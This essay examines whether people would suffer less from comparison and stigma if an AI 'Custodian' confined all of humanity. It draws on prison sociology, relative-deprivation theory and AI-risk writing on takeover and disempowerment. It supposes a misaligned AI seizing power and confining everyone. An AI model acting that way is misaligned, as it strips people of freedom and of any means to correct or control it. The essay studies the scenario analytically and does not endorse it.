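# Relative deprivation and stigma if all of humanity were confined together

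## The question and the argument behind it

Universal custody is an imagined scenario in which an artificial intelligence confines every living human and provides for all of them. People in prisons, asylums and camps suffer partly because people outside have more, rank higher and often look down on them. Under universal custody, nobody would be outside. Would confinement then hurt less? The answer depends on how much of a captive's misery comes from comparison and disgrace and how much comes from confinement itself, so the question belongs more to sociology and social psychology than to computer science.

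### The scenario

In the simplest version of the scenario, an AI system, or several acting together, controls every place where humans live. This report calls the controller the Custodian. Everyone has good food, a decent room, medical care and little to fear from their neighbours, but nobody may leave. No humans remain free anywhere, so there are no guards who go home after a shift and no foreign government negotiating for anyone's release.

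That leaves several things open, including how equal the rations are, whether people remember life before custody, and how it began. If a takeover killed half of humanity first, the survivors would grieve for reasons unrelated to comparing themselves with others, so in the cleanest version everyone enters alive.

This scenario is hypothetical, and writers on AI mostly discuss it as a side issue in the argument about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a race to superintelligent AI would end in human extinction. They consider whether AI might spare some humans in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The horse population fell by upwards of 80 percent from its peak around 1910, and the remaining horses survive because people like them. To keep humans, a superintelligence would have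 to find them useful or care about them in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would quickly stop being useful, since the AI could put the same matter and energy to better use. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI is unlikely to care about people in the right way. One that half-cared might edit them to suit its taste, or separate them so that they could not kill each other. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that an AI would even keep "some happy humans in a terrarium".

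Others put the odds of survival much higher. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates about a 25 percent chance of literal human extinction if misaligned AIs (ones that go badly against their developers' intentions) seize power. It argues that keeping humans alive, perhaps in a shelter while industry wrecks the planet outside, would probably take well under a billionth of the resources such AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight motive might be enough for them to do it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier post by Soares. Soares replied that he was not confidently ruling out some small future for humanity, in an alien zoo for instance.

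Long odds don't spoil the scenario for present purposes. It removes the free humans and keeps the confinement, which no real prison can do.

### Institutions, reference groups and comparative pain

In *Asylums* (1961), the sociologist Erving Goffman defined a "total institution" as a place where many people in a similar situation, cut off from wider society for a considerable time, live an enclosed and formally administered life together. His main case was the mental hospital. Prisons were his clear example, but he thought their prison-like features were also found in institutions whose members had broken no law. His list includes homes for the aged and the orphaned, sanatoria, jails, prisoner-of-war camps, barracks, ships, boarding schools and monasteries.

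In a total institution, people sleep, work and play on one site under one authority. Most people in modern societies do these things in different places, with different company and under different authorities. Inmates go through the day as a group, on a fixed schedule and under a single plan. A small staff supervises them, and inmates and staff tend to hold hostile stereotypes of each other.

Universal custody has the single authority and the barrier. It need not have the regimentation, since the Custodian could let people get up when they like. But it lacks the wider society from which, in Goffman's definition, the institution cuts people off. The staff he describes work eight-hour shifts and belong to that society, and the inmates come from it. So every total institution that anyone has studied has had a society outside it. Nobody has measured what captivity is like without one, so all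 the evidence on the question will be indirect.

Goffman's account of arrival at an institution shows why the outside might matter so much. A newcomer brings a sense of himself that his life at home had supported, and the institution removes that support through a series of humiliations. Goffman wrote that a new mental patient may badly want nobody to know him as a person who could come to this. He may stand by himself and refuse to talk, to avoid facing what he has become in other people's eyes. Some of that distress is about the ward, but a good part of it seems to be about being seen by others. Those others include fellow patients, which complicates the argument.

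A reference group is the set of people someone measures their own position against. It need not be the person's own group or the people nearest to them. A prisoner with a television may feel well off compared with the man in the next cell and badly off compared with a brother at home. Reference groups can also shift. Goffman called the sequence of changes an inmate goes through a "moral career", including changes in the framework by which the inmate judges himself and others.

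Comparative pain is suffering that would stop if there were no better-placed people for the sufferer to compare themselves with or be judged by, and everything else stayed the same. Envy of a cousin's new house would presumably stop, as would the shame of meeting a former colleague while in handcuffs, but toothache and boredom would continue.

Some pains of imprisonment depend on people outside without coming from comparison with them. A mother in prison who misses her free son is hurt by his absence, and his being better off has little to do with it. Locking him up somewhere else wouldn't help her, though locking him up with her might stop her missing him. So not every pain that involves someone outside can be attributed to comparison.

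### The argument

Nobody appears to have published the argument whole. Its parts are scattered through work on prisons, on relative deprivation (the resentful judgement that one is worse off than some standard) and on stigma (a label that marks people as lesser and costs them standing, applied by those with the power to make it stick). A reconstruction from those parts needs four premises:

1. Much of the suffering in institutions is comparative pain or comes from stigma.
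2. Those pains need a free human group, both as a standard to fall short of and as the people who do the looking down.
3. Universal custody contains no free human group.
4. Nothing else takes that group's place.

It follows that this share of the suffering disappears.

The conclusion compares two captives with the same food, room and locked door, one in a world where other people are free and one in a world where everyone is confined. It does not compare a captive with someone who is free today.

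The premise that no humans are free is true by stipulation. The other three premises are claims about how people think and behave, and any of them could be false.

The argument claims that much institutional suffering is comparative or stigmatic, and its importance depends on how much. Sociologists have listed what hurts about confinement, beginning with what Gresham Sykes called the pains of imprisonment, and some of the items would hurt even someone alone on a desert island. If comparison and stigma account for a twentieth of the suffering, the argument might be sound but hardly worth making, whereas a share of half would be a startling fact about captivity. One rough reason to think the share isn't trivial is that a monk and a convict, whose institutions are both on Goffman's list of total institutions, may keep similar hours in similar cells, yet one life can carry honour and the other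 disgrace. But the monk usually chose his cell and can usually leave it, and choice may explain most of the difference.

The claim that these pains need a *free* group is stronger than it looks. By definition, comparative pain requires only that someone else be better off, and that could be a fellow captive with a bigger room and more influence with the Custodian. For a free group to be necessary, it must also be true that captives compare themselves mainly with people outside and feel outsiders' contempt far more than their neighbours'. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

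The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing else would take the place of free humans. The AI itself, the other captives and the memory of having been free would all remain. One well-known scenario assumes that something does take their place. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the one labelled "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The thought experiment stipulates this reaction, so it counts only as an intuition. *If you’re not supposed to end up as a pet*, an online post, defends the opposite intuition by questioning whether human values rule out life as an AI's pet. Humans never had occasion to evolve an aversion to being an AI's pet specifically, so on an evolutionary account of values, any aversion would have to carry over from life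 under much more powerful humans.

A little bookkeeping shows how much the argument can afford to lose. Let *C* be the comparative and stigmatic suffering of a captive in an ordinary institution, and *B* all the rest. Under universal custody *C* goes to zero by hypothesis, some new comparative suffering *R* may appear, and *B* may change to *B′*. The captive's suffering then changes from *B* + *C* to *B′* + *R*, which is a reduction of

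*C* − *R* − (*B′* − *B*).

The strict version of the argument sets *R* to zero and assumes that *B′* equals *B*, but neither has to hold exactly. If captives come to envy the Custodian, but only half as much as prisoners envy the free, the argument is half as strong but still supports the same conclusion.

The argument also assumes that *B* stays the same, which none of the four premises states and which looks doubtful. Free people outrank captives, but they also visit them, write to them, send parcels, bring lawsuits and run the parole board. A prisoner with a release date can look forward to leaving, but if no humans are free, there is no obvious place to be released into. Removing outsiders removes their help and the prospect of release along with the envy, so *B′* could easily exceed *B*. If *B′* exceeds *B* by more than *C* − *R*, universal custody hurts more than ordinary custody, even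 though every comparative pain has shrunk.

### Pain, loss and wrong

People often confuse three questions: whether captives would feel less pain, whether they would have lost less, and whether the Custodian would be wronging them less. Suppose a trustee empties a child's inheritance and the child never finds out. The child feels no pain, but has still lost a great deal and has as strong a complaint against the trustee as any victim has.

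The literature on AI risk is mostly about loss. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilization could realistically take. His argument includes the premise that permanently and unintentionally disempowering nearly all humans would be such a catastrophe. He grants that readers who are optimistic about the future the AIs would create should judge the loss to be smaller. Still, the happiness of people in confinement would not settle the matter, because the value at stake includes everything civilization might otherwise have become. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining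 it. They add that this could happen even if humanity survived and prospered materially. Confining all of humanity with no way out would closely fit their definition.

Does a loss get smaller when everyone shares it? It does a bit for some goods. People value a title or a corner office partly because others lack one, so they would miss it less if all ranks disappeared together. Freedom of movement is different, because people who lose it get none of it back when their neighbours lose it too.

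*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) recounts an old argument for slavery, which held that there was no reason to free a slave who could be happy without autonomy, since shelter, education and food would make up for the lost freedom. One can reject that argument and hold that the slave was wronged without disputing that he was happy. The same paper describes a free person as someone who does not live in servitude to another and so is not subject to the other's arbitrary power. By that standard, good treatment does not make a confined person free. A man whom the state locks up because of his ancestry can also object that it singled him out. If all of humanity were confined, nobody could make that objection, but everyone could still object to being confined.

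The available evidence is mainly about felt pain. Psychologists and sociologists can ask people how distressed, angry or ashamed they are, and see whether their answers change when the people around them are richer, freer or in the same trouble. They can't use surveys to establish whether a civilization has lost its future, or whether a Custodian has any right to confine it. A reader could therefore accept all four premises, conclude that captives would suffer less if no humans were free, and still regard universal custody as a catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense.

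## Which pains of confinement depend on free outsiders

The argument's opening premise is that much of the suffering in institutions comes from comparison or stigma. That is easier to judge against a list of what causes the suffering. The best-known list comes from the sociologist Gresham Sykes, who studied the New Jersey State Prison, a maximum-security prison for men, in the 1950s. In *The Society of Captives* (1958) he named five deprivations: of liberty, goods and services, heterosexual relationships, autonomy and security. Sykes believed that severe bodily suffering had long since disappeared from the official regime, but that prison still attacked the prisoner's sense of his own worth, which he thought could do as much harm as physical cruelty.

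We can sort the five pains by supposing that one of Sykes's prisoners keeps the same cell, meals and rules while everyone else on Earth is locked up in the same way. Any pain that then stops must have depended on free people. That alone doesn't show that it came from comparing himself with them, since he might have missed them or relied on them for something.

### Sykes's five deprivations

Sykes called the loss of liberty a double loss because prisoners can't leave the prison or move freely inside it. According to *Pain in police detention* (Skinns and Wooff, 2020), he thought it also meant losing contact with friends and family, being morally rejected and stigmatised, and losing any claim to be a trusted member of society. A University of Leicester blog post on penal colonies also cites Sykes on loneliness, boredom, and degradations such as the shaved head, the uniform and the number in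 place of a name.

Moral rejection is the best evidence in Sykes that some pains of confinement depend on free outsiders. His prisoners knew that a free community had judged them unfit to live in it, and they were reminded of this almost every time they saw the wall. If all humans were confined, there would be no free community to make that judgment.

But universal custody removes the guilty verdict as well as the free community, since no court convicted these captives. If a state kept one innocent man in a comfortable house for life because he carried a dangerous infection, he would have billions of free people to compare himself with, and many of them would fear him, but he would have much less reason than a convict to feel morally condemned. So some of the relief that the argument attributes to the absence of free humans could come from confining people without blaming them. Sykes's evidence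 can't separate the two effects, because his prisoners lived with both the verdict and the outsiders.

It is harder to say whether the degradations of confinement depend on free outsiders. According to LibreTexts' textbook page *Diminished sense of self worth and personal value*, some prisoners feel that their degraded living conditions keep reminding them of their low status, and in extreme cases they come to think they deserve nothing better. A Custodian that shaved heads and assigned numbers could presumably produce some of this even if no human were free, though a shaved head may matter less when everyone has one. People would certainly still be locked in and bored. Whether they were separated from their families would depend on how the Custodian housed them.

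The pain of lacking goods and services seems to depend more on comparison with other people. The prisoners Sykes studied were not often hungry, cold or wet, but they had no right to own anything, even a blanket, and he described their surroundings as "harshly Spartan". He thought this hurt so deeply because modern culture attaches social value to possessions. If nobody on Earth owned a blanket, owning none would not affect a person's standing. A prisoner may also want a few things that nobody can take away from him, and that wish depends less on what other people own.

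Confinement doesn't require depriving captives of goods. According to the University of Leicester post, many regimes let transported convicts own things, largely to save money on their upkeep. Convicts kept livestock at Bencoolen (on Sumatra) and in the Andaman Islands, and others from Bermuda to Japan made and traded crafts. If a Custodian were at least as generous, its captives would feel the lack of goods less to begin with, so they would gain less from the disappearance of people who own more.

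The deprivation of heterosexual relationships also depends on outsiders, but mostly because they are the missing partners. Sykes treated involuntary celibacy as a figurative castration that did serious physical and psychological harm. His prisoners were all men, and the women they might have lived with were outside the prison. Universal custody would confine everyone, so this pain would largely disappear unless the Custodian kept the sexes apart. The men would be better off than those in the New Jersey State Prison, but this doesn't support an argument about comparison, because the improvement would come from having company. Some penal colonies partly reduced this deprivation. Authorities in the Andamans and French Guiana encouraged convict women, free women and convicts' families to come, though not always successfully.

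Sykes traced the loss of autonomy to rules that governed small matters, such as when to eat and sleep, and that officials rarely explained. He thought prisoners often resented the triviality of the control most. They depended on their captors much as children depend on adults, which threatened their self-image as grown men. Being treated like a child is partly an insult about rank, and it may hurt more when other adults are running their own lives. But a man who can't decide when to go to bed lacks autonomy whether or not people elsewhere have it. This pain depends on having a captor, and people would still have one if all of humanity were confined.

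Finally, the loss of security has almost nothing to do with outsiders, because fellow prisoners cause it. Sykes meant the anxiety of living for years at close quarters with men who might attack, and the need to stand up to them as a test of manhood. If all of humanity were confined, a much smaller proportion of captives would be violent than in a maximum-security prison, and the scenario stipulates that captives have little to fear from their neighbours, so this anxiety should mostly disappear. However, Ievins and Crewe describe a community of imprisoned sex offenders that was largely safe but still anxious, because its members were preoccupied with showing that they were good people. Some of that anxiety may come from the contempt of free people, and some from living among neighbours who are also making moral judgements.

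| Deprivation | What depends on free people | What would remain under universal custody |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Moral rejection by the free community; separation from free family and friends | The locked door, limits on movement, boredom |
| Goods and services | Having less than free people have | Having nothing securely one's own, if the Custodian forbids property |
| Heterosexual relationships | The absence of free partners, which is not a comparison | Little, if men and women can live together |
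| Autonomy | The insult of being managed while other adults are not | Dependence on a captor; petty or unexplained rules |
| Security | Almost nothing | Fear of fellow captives, if the Custodian fails to protect them |

Sykes studied one men's prison in one decade, and critics have objected to this narrow scope. Skinns and Wooff collect the objections, including that he neglected race and gender and paid too little attention to causes of pain outside the prison. This last objection may or may not mean that more of the pain depends on free outsiders, since prisoners may bring in pain from poverty or a violent childhood that has nothing to do with free people's advantages. Bucerius, Berardi and Haggerty (2022) interviewed women prisoners in Canada and found that Sykes's pains were often only a small part of the story. They argue that the women's accounts need to be understood in the context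 of settler colonialism. A list based on their interviews would include different pains, and the share that depends on free outsiders might also differ.

### Goffman's home world

Goffman's account relies on the outside even more than Sykes's does. In his essay on total institutions, reprinted at length in Bernstein and Goffman's *Asylum(s)*, he wrote that inmates arrive with a "presenting culture" from a "home world", meaning the way of life they took for granted until admission. He thought institutions kept up a tension between the home world and the institutional world and used it as "strategic leverage in the management of men", rather than trying to replace the inmates' culture with their own. He wrote that the full meaning of being "in" doesn't exist for the inmate apart from the special meaning of "getting out".

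If nobody can get out because there is no outside, being "in" loses part of its meaning and perhaps hurts less. Goffman saw reason to exclude orphanages from his list of total institutions because a child who grows up in one has no earlier home world to compare it with. He made an exception for orphans who absorb the outside world's culture "by some process of cultural osmosis" while the institution denies them that world. By the same reasoning, children born under universal custody would feel no tension between home world and institution unless they absorbed the old world's culture from their elders.

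But Goffman was deciding which institutions belonged in his category, and he made no claim that orphans were content. A child in a harsh orphanage can be lonely or frightened without having lost a former life, so the absence of the tension Goffman described is weak evidence that the child isn't suffering.

People who remember life before custody would have lost their home world as a place but kept its habits and expectations. An institution's leverage over inmates probably depends on both. Inmates behave partly because they want visits, privileges and eventually release, so a Custodian with no outside world to offer would have less to bargain with. The captives would be free of that pressure but would also have less to hope for.

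Goffman also listed losses that an inmate may never make up, such as time not spent on education, promotion, courting or raising children. Some of these losses matter partly because other people get ahead. A woman who leaves prison at forty may be fifteen years behind her contemporaries at work. If they had been in custody too, she would be level with them, but she would still have missed her daughter's childhood. Universal custody would also remove only part of the harm of "civil death", the loss of legal rights such as voting, writing cheques or contesting a divorce. A prisoner without the vote would no longer be marked out from people who have it but, like everyone else, he would still have no say.

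### Depth, weight and tightness

Prisons have changed since Sykes and Goffman wrote, and so have prisoners' complaints. In *Depth, weight, tightness*, Crewe (2011) described the newer complaints, drawing on research mainly in men's prisons in England and Wales. He took two terms from earlier researchers. "Depth" is distance from release and the feeling of being buried under layers of security. "Weight" is the psychological burden of prison life, which depends on factors such as conditions, discipline and relations with staff.

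Crewe added "tightness" to describe control that is softer but harder to escape. Staff may rarely shout at a prisoner, but their reports on him affect his privileges and his release. He has to manage his own behaviour without quite knowing what they want. One prisoner, Carter, recalled that assessors turned him away from a course because he didn't have enough "defects" to benefit from it, and told him this was as good as a pass. His parole papers then said he hadn't done enough courses. Another, Martin, was asked on a course how he would react to meeting an ex-girlfriend with her new partner. He answered that he would say hello, but the tutor didn't believe him. He then said he would buy the man a drink and "glass him", and the tutor said he had expected that answer.

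Depth is a prisoner's distance from the free world, so it requires that a free world exist, but not that anyone there be richer than the prisoner or despise him. If nobody could ever be released, one might say either that every captive was at infinite depth or that depth no longer meant anything. Which felt true would probably depend on whether the captives still hoped to get out.

The weight of confinement would mostly remain if no humans were free, because a harsh regime is a burden whether or not outsiders see it. The main part that would disappear is the contempt of free guards.

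Tightness depends partly on a free world outside, because much of it comes from control over release. A prisoner called Stephen told Crewe that he didn't care too much about conditions: "Keeping me in longer is how they can hurt me." A Custodian that released nobody couldn't make that threat. It might also remove much of the uncertainty that was a serious problem in the prisons Crewe described. More than 13,000 prisoners in England and Wales, over one in seven, were then serving indefinite sentences. Several prisoners told him that the older, stricter regimes had been easier in one respect, because they knew where they stood. Clear and permanent rules might therefore hurt less than vague ones, though permanence brings its own despair, and Crewe's prisoners were comparing regimes that both eventually released people.

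Psychological assessment has the most to do with stigma among the pains Crewe groups under tightness. A prisoner may think of himself as a committed father or a talented painter, while his file describes him as someone with an "anti-social personality". The label can stay with him for years. Free people write it, partly to protect the free public, so universal custody would remove both the writers and that reason for writing. But the Custodian could still keep files, for instance to identify captives who might hurt each other or resist. Prisoners also complained to Crewe about decisions made at levels they could never reach, where they couldn't negotiate as they could with an officer on the wing. An AI Custodian might well make this remoteness worse.

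Crewe's interviews also suggest that good provision is not enough to prevent harm. He judged that conditions in English and Welsh prisons had improved in recent decades but remained psychologically damaging. One prisoner said, "it's cushier, but it hurts you in other ways". *Gorillas… and Real Hemen*, an early review of Sykes's book in Dissent, similarly argued that a prisoner with adequate food and housing still lives in deprivation.

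### Confinement with less disgrace

Prison confines and disgraces people at the same time. If people also suffer the pains on these lists in institutions that confine them without disgracing them, disgrace can't be the whole cause.

Police cells offer a partial test, since most people in them have not been convicted in the case at hand. Suspects in England stay for nine or ten hours on average. Skinns and Wooff used 532 hours of observation and 97 interviews, 50 of them with detainees, from custody areas in four English police forces in 2014 and 2015. Detainees felt that they were cut off, had nothing and had lost control, which matches three of Sykes's deprivations. They also suffered from not knowing what would happen next, and from the noise and physical conditions of the cells. Staff could ease or worsen all of this by how they used their authority.

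So several of the classic pains can appear within hours, long before a person has settled into being a convict. The test is imperfect, because an arrest is itself an accusation, and a detainee may wonder what his employer will think. Skinns and Wooff also describe detention as a mirror on people's lives outside, in which they may notice how much they value their liberty. They are comparing detention mostly with their own lives that same morning.

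Barracks and convents carry less disgrace still, and some of the people in them enjoy public respect, yet Goffman found plenty of humiliation there. He quoted an account of a nun who had to kneel with a bowl, beg soup from the others spoonful by spoonful, and swallow all of it, knowing that one rebellious look could mean doing it again. The Rule of St Benedict told abbots to inspect the monks' beds for private property. T. E. Lawrence, writing about an air force training depot, complained that men paid for all twenty-four hours of the day could take no pride in doing a job well, because afterwards they had another job to do instead of a fireside to return to.

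Goffman's most useful example is a military academy that deliberately suppressed comparison. For two months, new cadets couldn't leave the base or mix with anyone who wasn't a cadet. They wore uniforms from the first day, couldn't receive money from home, and treated wealth and family background as taboo. The aim was to make a unified group out of people of high and low status. The academy hid the outside world about as completely as an ordinary institution can, yet Goffman still used it to illustrate how an institution strips a newcomer of his former roles.

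These cases show that an institution can humiliate people whom nobody outside despises, but not how much the humiliation hurts. Goffman picked them as illustrations, from memoirs and other people's reports, and had no measure of distress to compare a cadet with a convict. Choice also matters, as it did with the monk and the convict. Goffman noted that a voluntary recruit has already partly withdrawn from his home world, so the break hurts him less. A nun may even value the humiliation as penance. Universal custody would offer neither the choice nor, for most people, the religious purpose, so a captive might suffer more than a nun under the same rules, even with no free human to envy.

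### Why the list gives no share

Counting the rows would be a poor way to estimate how much suffering depends on free outsiders. Moral rejection is one item among many in Sykes, but one prisoner might mind it more than all the others combined, while another might have stopped thinking about it after a month. Sykes's book doesn't show how common either reaction is, and Skinns and Wooff note that one early reviewer already found the book too brief and short of data.

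The rows also affect each other. Sykes thought that all five deprivations hurt by damaging the prisoner's sense of self-worth. If he was right, disgrace could make a bare cell more depressing and a petty order more insulting, and some of the pain the table lists as remaining would lessen once nobody was free. *C* would include this added pain, so it could be much larger than the pain of rejection alone. It could also be small, if prisoners get used to disgrace faster than to being locked in. Testing this would require people who live in similar conditions but compare themselves with different groups, and a measure of how much worse one set of them feels.

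## What relative deprivation is and how strongly it predicts distress

*The American Soldier* (Stouffer, 1949) used US War Department surveys from the Second World War to describe how soldiers adjusted to army life. Military policemen were more satisfied with their promotions than airmen were, although airmen rose much faster. Samuel Stouffer, the sociologist who directed the research, thought the men were comparing themselves with their own colleagues, as Pettigrew (2015) recounts in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*. A military policeman who wasn't promoted knew many others in the same position, whereas an airman who wasn't promoted knew many similar men who had been. The men rarely met soldiers from the other branch, so they were unlikely to compare themselves with them. Stouffer called this idea relative deprivation.

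He explained the mood of black soldiers in the same way. Those in camps in the segregated South were more satisfied than those in northern camps. Stouffer reasoned that the soldiers compared themselves with black civilians living nearby, whose situation, as Walker and Smith (2002) note in *Relative Deprivation*, was much worse in the South. But he didn't measure these comparisons, only inferred them afterwards to explain his results, so the surveys suggested the theory without testing it.

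If he was right, universal custody might put everyone in the military police's position. Nobody would be moving up, so nobody would feel left behind. But a prisoner who mostly compares himself with the men on his wing may already give little thought to free people, so confining them too would do little to ease his sense of relative deprivation. Similarly, Crosby found that most working women compared themselves with other working women, which helps explain why those who earned less than their male colleagues weren't angrier.

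### When people feel deprived

Relative deprivation involves resenting a gap as unfair. A convict who thinks he deserved his sentence may therefore know that free people live better and still not feel relatively deprived. Captives who had done nothing wrong would find it harder to accept their position, unless the Custodian persuaded them that the arrangement was fair. Pettigrew cites research in New Zealand in which individual deprivation was less strongly related to well-being among people who believed their social system was just.

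Yitzhaki (1979), in *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*, quotes a more detailed definition that the sociologist W. G. Runciman gave in 1966. Roughly, a person is relatively deprived of something, X, when he:

1. does not have X;
2. sees someone as having X, possibly himself at an earlier or expected time;
3. wants X;
4. thinks it feasible that he should have X.

If X is freedom, captives under universal custody would lack it, and most would want it, at least at first. They would see no other humans enjoying it. But Runciman also counted comparisons with oneself, so a captive who remembered being free, or expected to be free one day, could still be relatively deprived. He added that what the person perceives need not be true. If captives believed a rumour that some humans still lived freely in Antarctica, they could envy those people whether or not they existed. To prevent this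 envy, a Custodian would have to confine everyone and also convince the captives that nobody was free.

Inescapable custody might also prevent relative deprivation by making freedom look impossible. By Runciman's definition, a captive who saw no feasible way out would not be relatively deprived of freedom, however badly he wanted it. But a prisoner serving life without parole can also lose all hope of release while billions of other people remain free. His hopelessness depends on being unable to get out, and much less on how many others are confined. Confining everyone else would add to it mainly by leaving no one free to help him, and it would be odd to count that as a benefit to him.

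Psychologists also disagree about whether feasibility belongs in the definition. According to Walker and Smith, earlier researchers took contradictory positions on it, and Crosby and others later cut the list to two conditions: wanting something one lacks and feeling that one deserves it. This weakens the argument, because neither condition requires anyone else to be free. People may learn what they deserve partly from what others have. Someone who has never heard of paid holidays, for example, is unlikely to feel entitled to them. But people who remembered being free would hardly need to see others free to feel that they deserved freedom.

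*A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, by Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, summarises Robert Folger's theory that people resent their situation when they can imagine a better outcome and a more legitimate procedure that could have produced it, and when things seem unlikely to improve soon. Hopelessness would therefore add to resentment under Folger's theory, whereas under Runciman's it would end relative deprivation. Both could be right about different times. A new captive might be furious that there was no way out, and twenty years later might have stopped thinking of freedom as something he could have.

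### Individual and group deprivation

Runciman also distinguished individual deprivation, which people feel on their own account, from group deprivation, which they feel on behalf of a group they belong to. A prisoner may be angry that the man in the next cell has an easier job, or about how the country treats prisoners in general. Runciman thought the most deprived people were those dissatisfied both with their group's position and with their own membership of it. Osborne et al. (2013), in *Doubling down on deprivation*, looked for such people in two studies by grouping respondents by their patterns of answers, but didn't find them as a distinct type. Individual deprivation was moderate in every pattern, while group deprivation varied considerably.

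Anger about one's own treatment and anger about the treatment of one's group seem to go with different reactions. In a survey of university staff described by Smith and colleagues, those who were angry that their own pay was worse than they deserved reported more stress, with a correlation of 0.38 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who were angry that their university paid its staff less than comparable universities did were more willing to protest, with a correlation of 0.33.

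Universal custody would leave no free people, the human group that prisoners can most obviously resent, but captives could still envy each other. So it might reduce collective anger at free people more than it reduces personal stress. Captives might still feel collective anger, directed at the Custodian instead. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people felt group deprivation when they saw the difference between groups as illegitimate, thought it unlikely to change without a collective challenge, and saw no way to move from one group to the other. Captives who thought of the Custodian as a rival group could easily see their situation this way, since no human can become an AI.

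A prisoner's comparison with his free brother is harder to classify. He may be comparing two brothers whose lives turned out differently, or a prisoner and a free man. Smith and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in a woman's comparison of her working situation with that of male employees.

### Putting a number on comparison

The economist Shlomo Yitzhaki turned Runciman's idea into a formula. Runciman had observed that the more people a man sees promoted when he is not, the more comparisons he can make that leave him feeling deprived. Yitzhaki therefore took each unit of income that a person lacks and asked what proportion of the reference group has it. He added these proportions up, from the person's own income, *y*, to the highest income in the group, *h*. If *F*(*z*) is the proportion of people whose income is no higher than *z*, the person's deprivation is

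*D*(*y*) = ∫ [1 − *F*(*z*)] d*z*, with *z* running from *y* to *h*.

Stark and Budzinski (2024), in *The Merger of Populations as a Revision of Comparison Space*, use an equivalent version that is easier to work with. They add up the gaps between a person and everyone better off, then divide by the number of people in the group. In one of their examples, six people have incomes of 1, 2, 6, 6, 6 and 8. The person with 2 is behind three people by 4 and one person by 6. These gaps total 18, and dividing by six gives a deprivation of 3. The person with 1 adds nothing to the total because the formula counts only gaps with people who are better off.

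We can replace income with freedom, scoring a free person 100 and a confined person 20. These scores are invented, so only the differences between the results matter.

| People the captive counts, including himself | Calculation | Captive's deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven free people and three captives | 7 × 80 ÷ 10 | 56 |
| Ten equal captives | no gaps | 0 |
| Ten captives, two of them with 10 extra points of privilege | 2 × 10 ÷ 10 | 2 (for each of the other eight) |
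| Ten equal captives and ten custodians who score 100 | 10 × 80 ÷ 20 | 40 |

The argument predicts the fall from 56 to 0 when the last free people disappear, but most of it would happen earlier. With one free person left among the ten, each captive would score only 8.

These results depend on whom the prisoner compares himself with. A prisoner in the mixed group who compared himself only with the other two prisoners would already score 0, so universal custody would not lower his score. This is a numerical version of Stouffer's local comparison. The formula can't show whether real prisoners think that way, because whoever uses it has to choose the reference group first.

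Equal captives would also score 0 if the Custodian kept them all in a dungeon, and so would ten equally well-off free people. Yitzhaki proved that the average deprivation in a group equals its average income multiplied by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same. So equality removes all deprivation of this kind, however little people have. In the earlier accounting, the index covers only the comparative suffering that goes into *C* and *R*, and leaves out *B*, which includes boredom and confinement.

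Custodians can raise the captives' score without taking anything from them. Stark and Budzinski study populations that merge and whose members start comparing themselves with each other. Even if nobody's income changes, people who were equal among themselves may now compare themselves with someone richer. Similarly, ten equal captives would each score 0 if they ignored their ten custodians, and 40 if they began comparing themselves with the custodians, even if their food and rooms stayed the same.

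People might not compare themselves with machines. If they did, their scores under the formula would depend oddly on the number of machines. With one custodian and ten captives, each captive scores about 7, but with one custodian and eight billion captives, each scores almost zero. Captives who depended entirely on a single all-powerful system would probably not be comforted by the fact that there was only one.

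Researchers who use the index on real populations also struggle to choose the reference group. *Use of the Yitzhaki Index As a Test of Relative Deprivation*, a review focusing on 14 health studies, treats this as a major difficulty. In related research, researchers usually deal with it by assuming that people compare themselves with others of a similar age or education, or with people who live nearby. Smith and colleagues object that nobody knows whether the people in these studies made such comparisons.

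### How strongly it predicts distress

Smith and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their 2012 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, by including only studies that had asked people directly how they compared with some standard. Of more than 860 studies of relative deprivation, 210 met their conditions. These covered 293 samples and 186,073 respondents in 30 countries, and the latest dated from January 2010.

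The average correlation between relative deprivation and all the outcomes was small, at 0.14 across samples. It was 0.17 across the 188 tests of what Smith and colleagues call internal states, which include stress, anxiety, depression, self-esteem and physical health. Squaring that correlation suggests that relative deprivation accounts for roughly 3 percent of the differences between people in these states. Smith and colleagues found no strong sign that journals had exaggerated the overall effect by favouring positive results, although the average correlation was lower in unpublished work.

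One reason for the low figures is that many of the studies asked only whether a gap existed. A popular method has people place themselves on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life to the best. A man who accepts his position and a man who is furious about it can both choose the fourth rung, but the theory applies only to the second. Smith and colleagues therefore expected better predictions from measures that also asked how people felt about the gap or whether they thought it unfair. Across all outcomes, the average correlation was 0.12 for tests without such questions and 0.17 for tests with them. It rose to 0.23 when the measure was also reliable and matched the outcome, for example when individual deprivation was used to predict an individual's behaviour and group deprivation to predict protest. In nine projects that asked specifically about anger or resentment, it was 0.34.

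There is less evidence that asking about resentment improves prediction when the outcome is distress. For internal states, the correlation was 0.16 when the measure left out feelings and 0.20 when it included them, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pettigrew reports a higher correlation, 0.27, for tests that included feelings and also asked about individual deprivation. A correlation of that size would account for about 7 percent of the variation between people. Some of the correlation may come from overlap between the questions, since a miserable person is likely to report more resentment and more stress whatever the cause.

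It is also unclear whether relative deprivation causes distress or distress causes people to feel deprived. Most of the data came from one-time surveys, and only twelve studies were longitudinal and three experimental. The longitudinal tests gave about the same average correlation as the others, which is mildly reassuring. But Smith and colleagues accept that people who are already depressed or anxious may be more likely to notice unfair disadvantages. If that explains much of the correlation, having no free people to compare themselves with would give unhappy captives less to resent but leave them just as unhappy.

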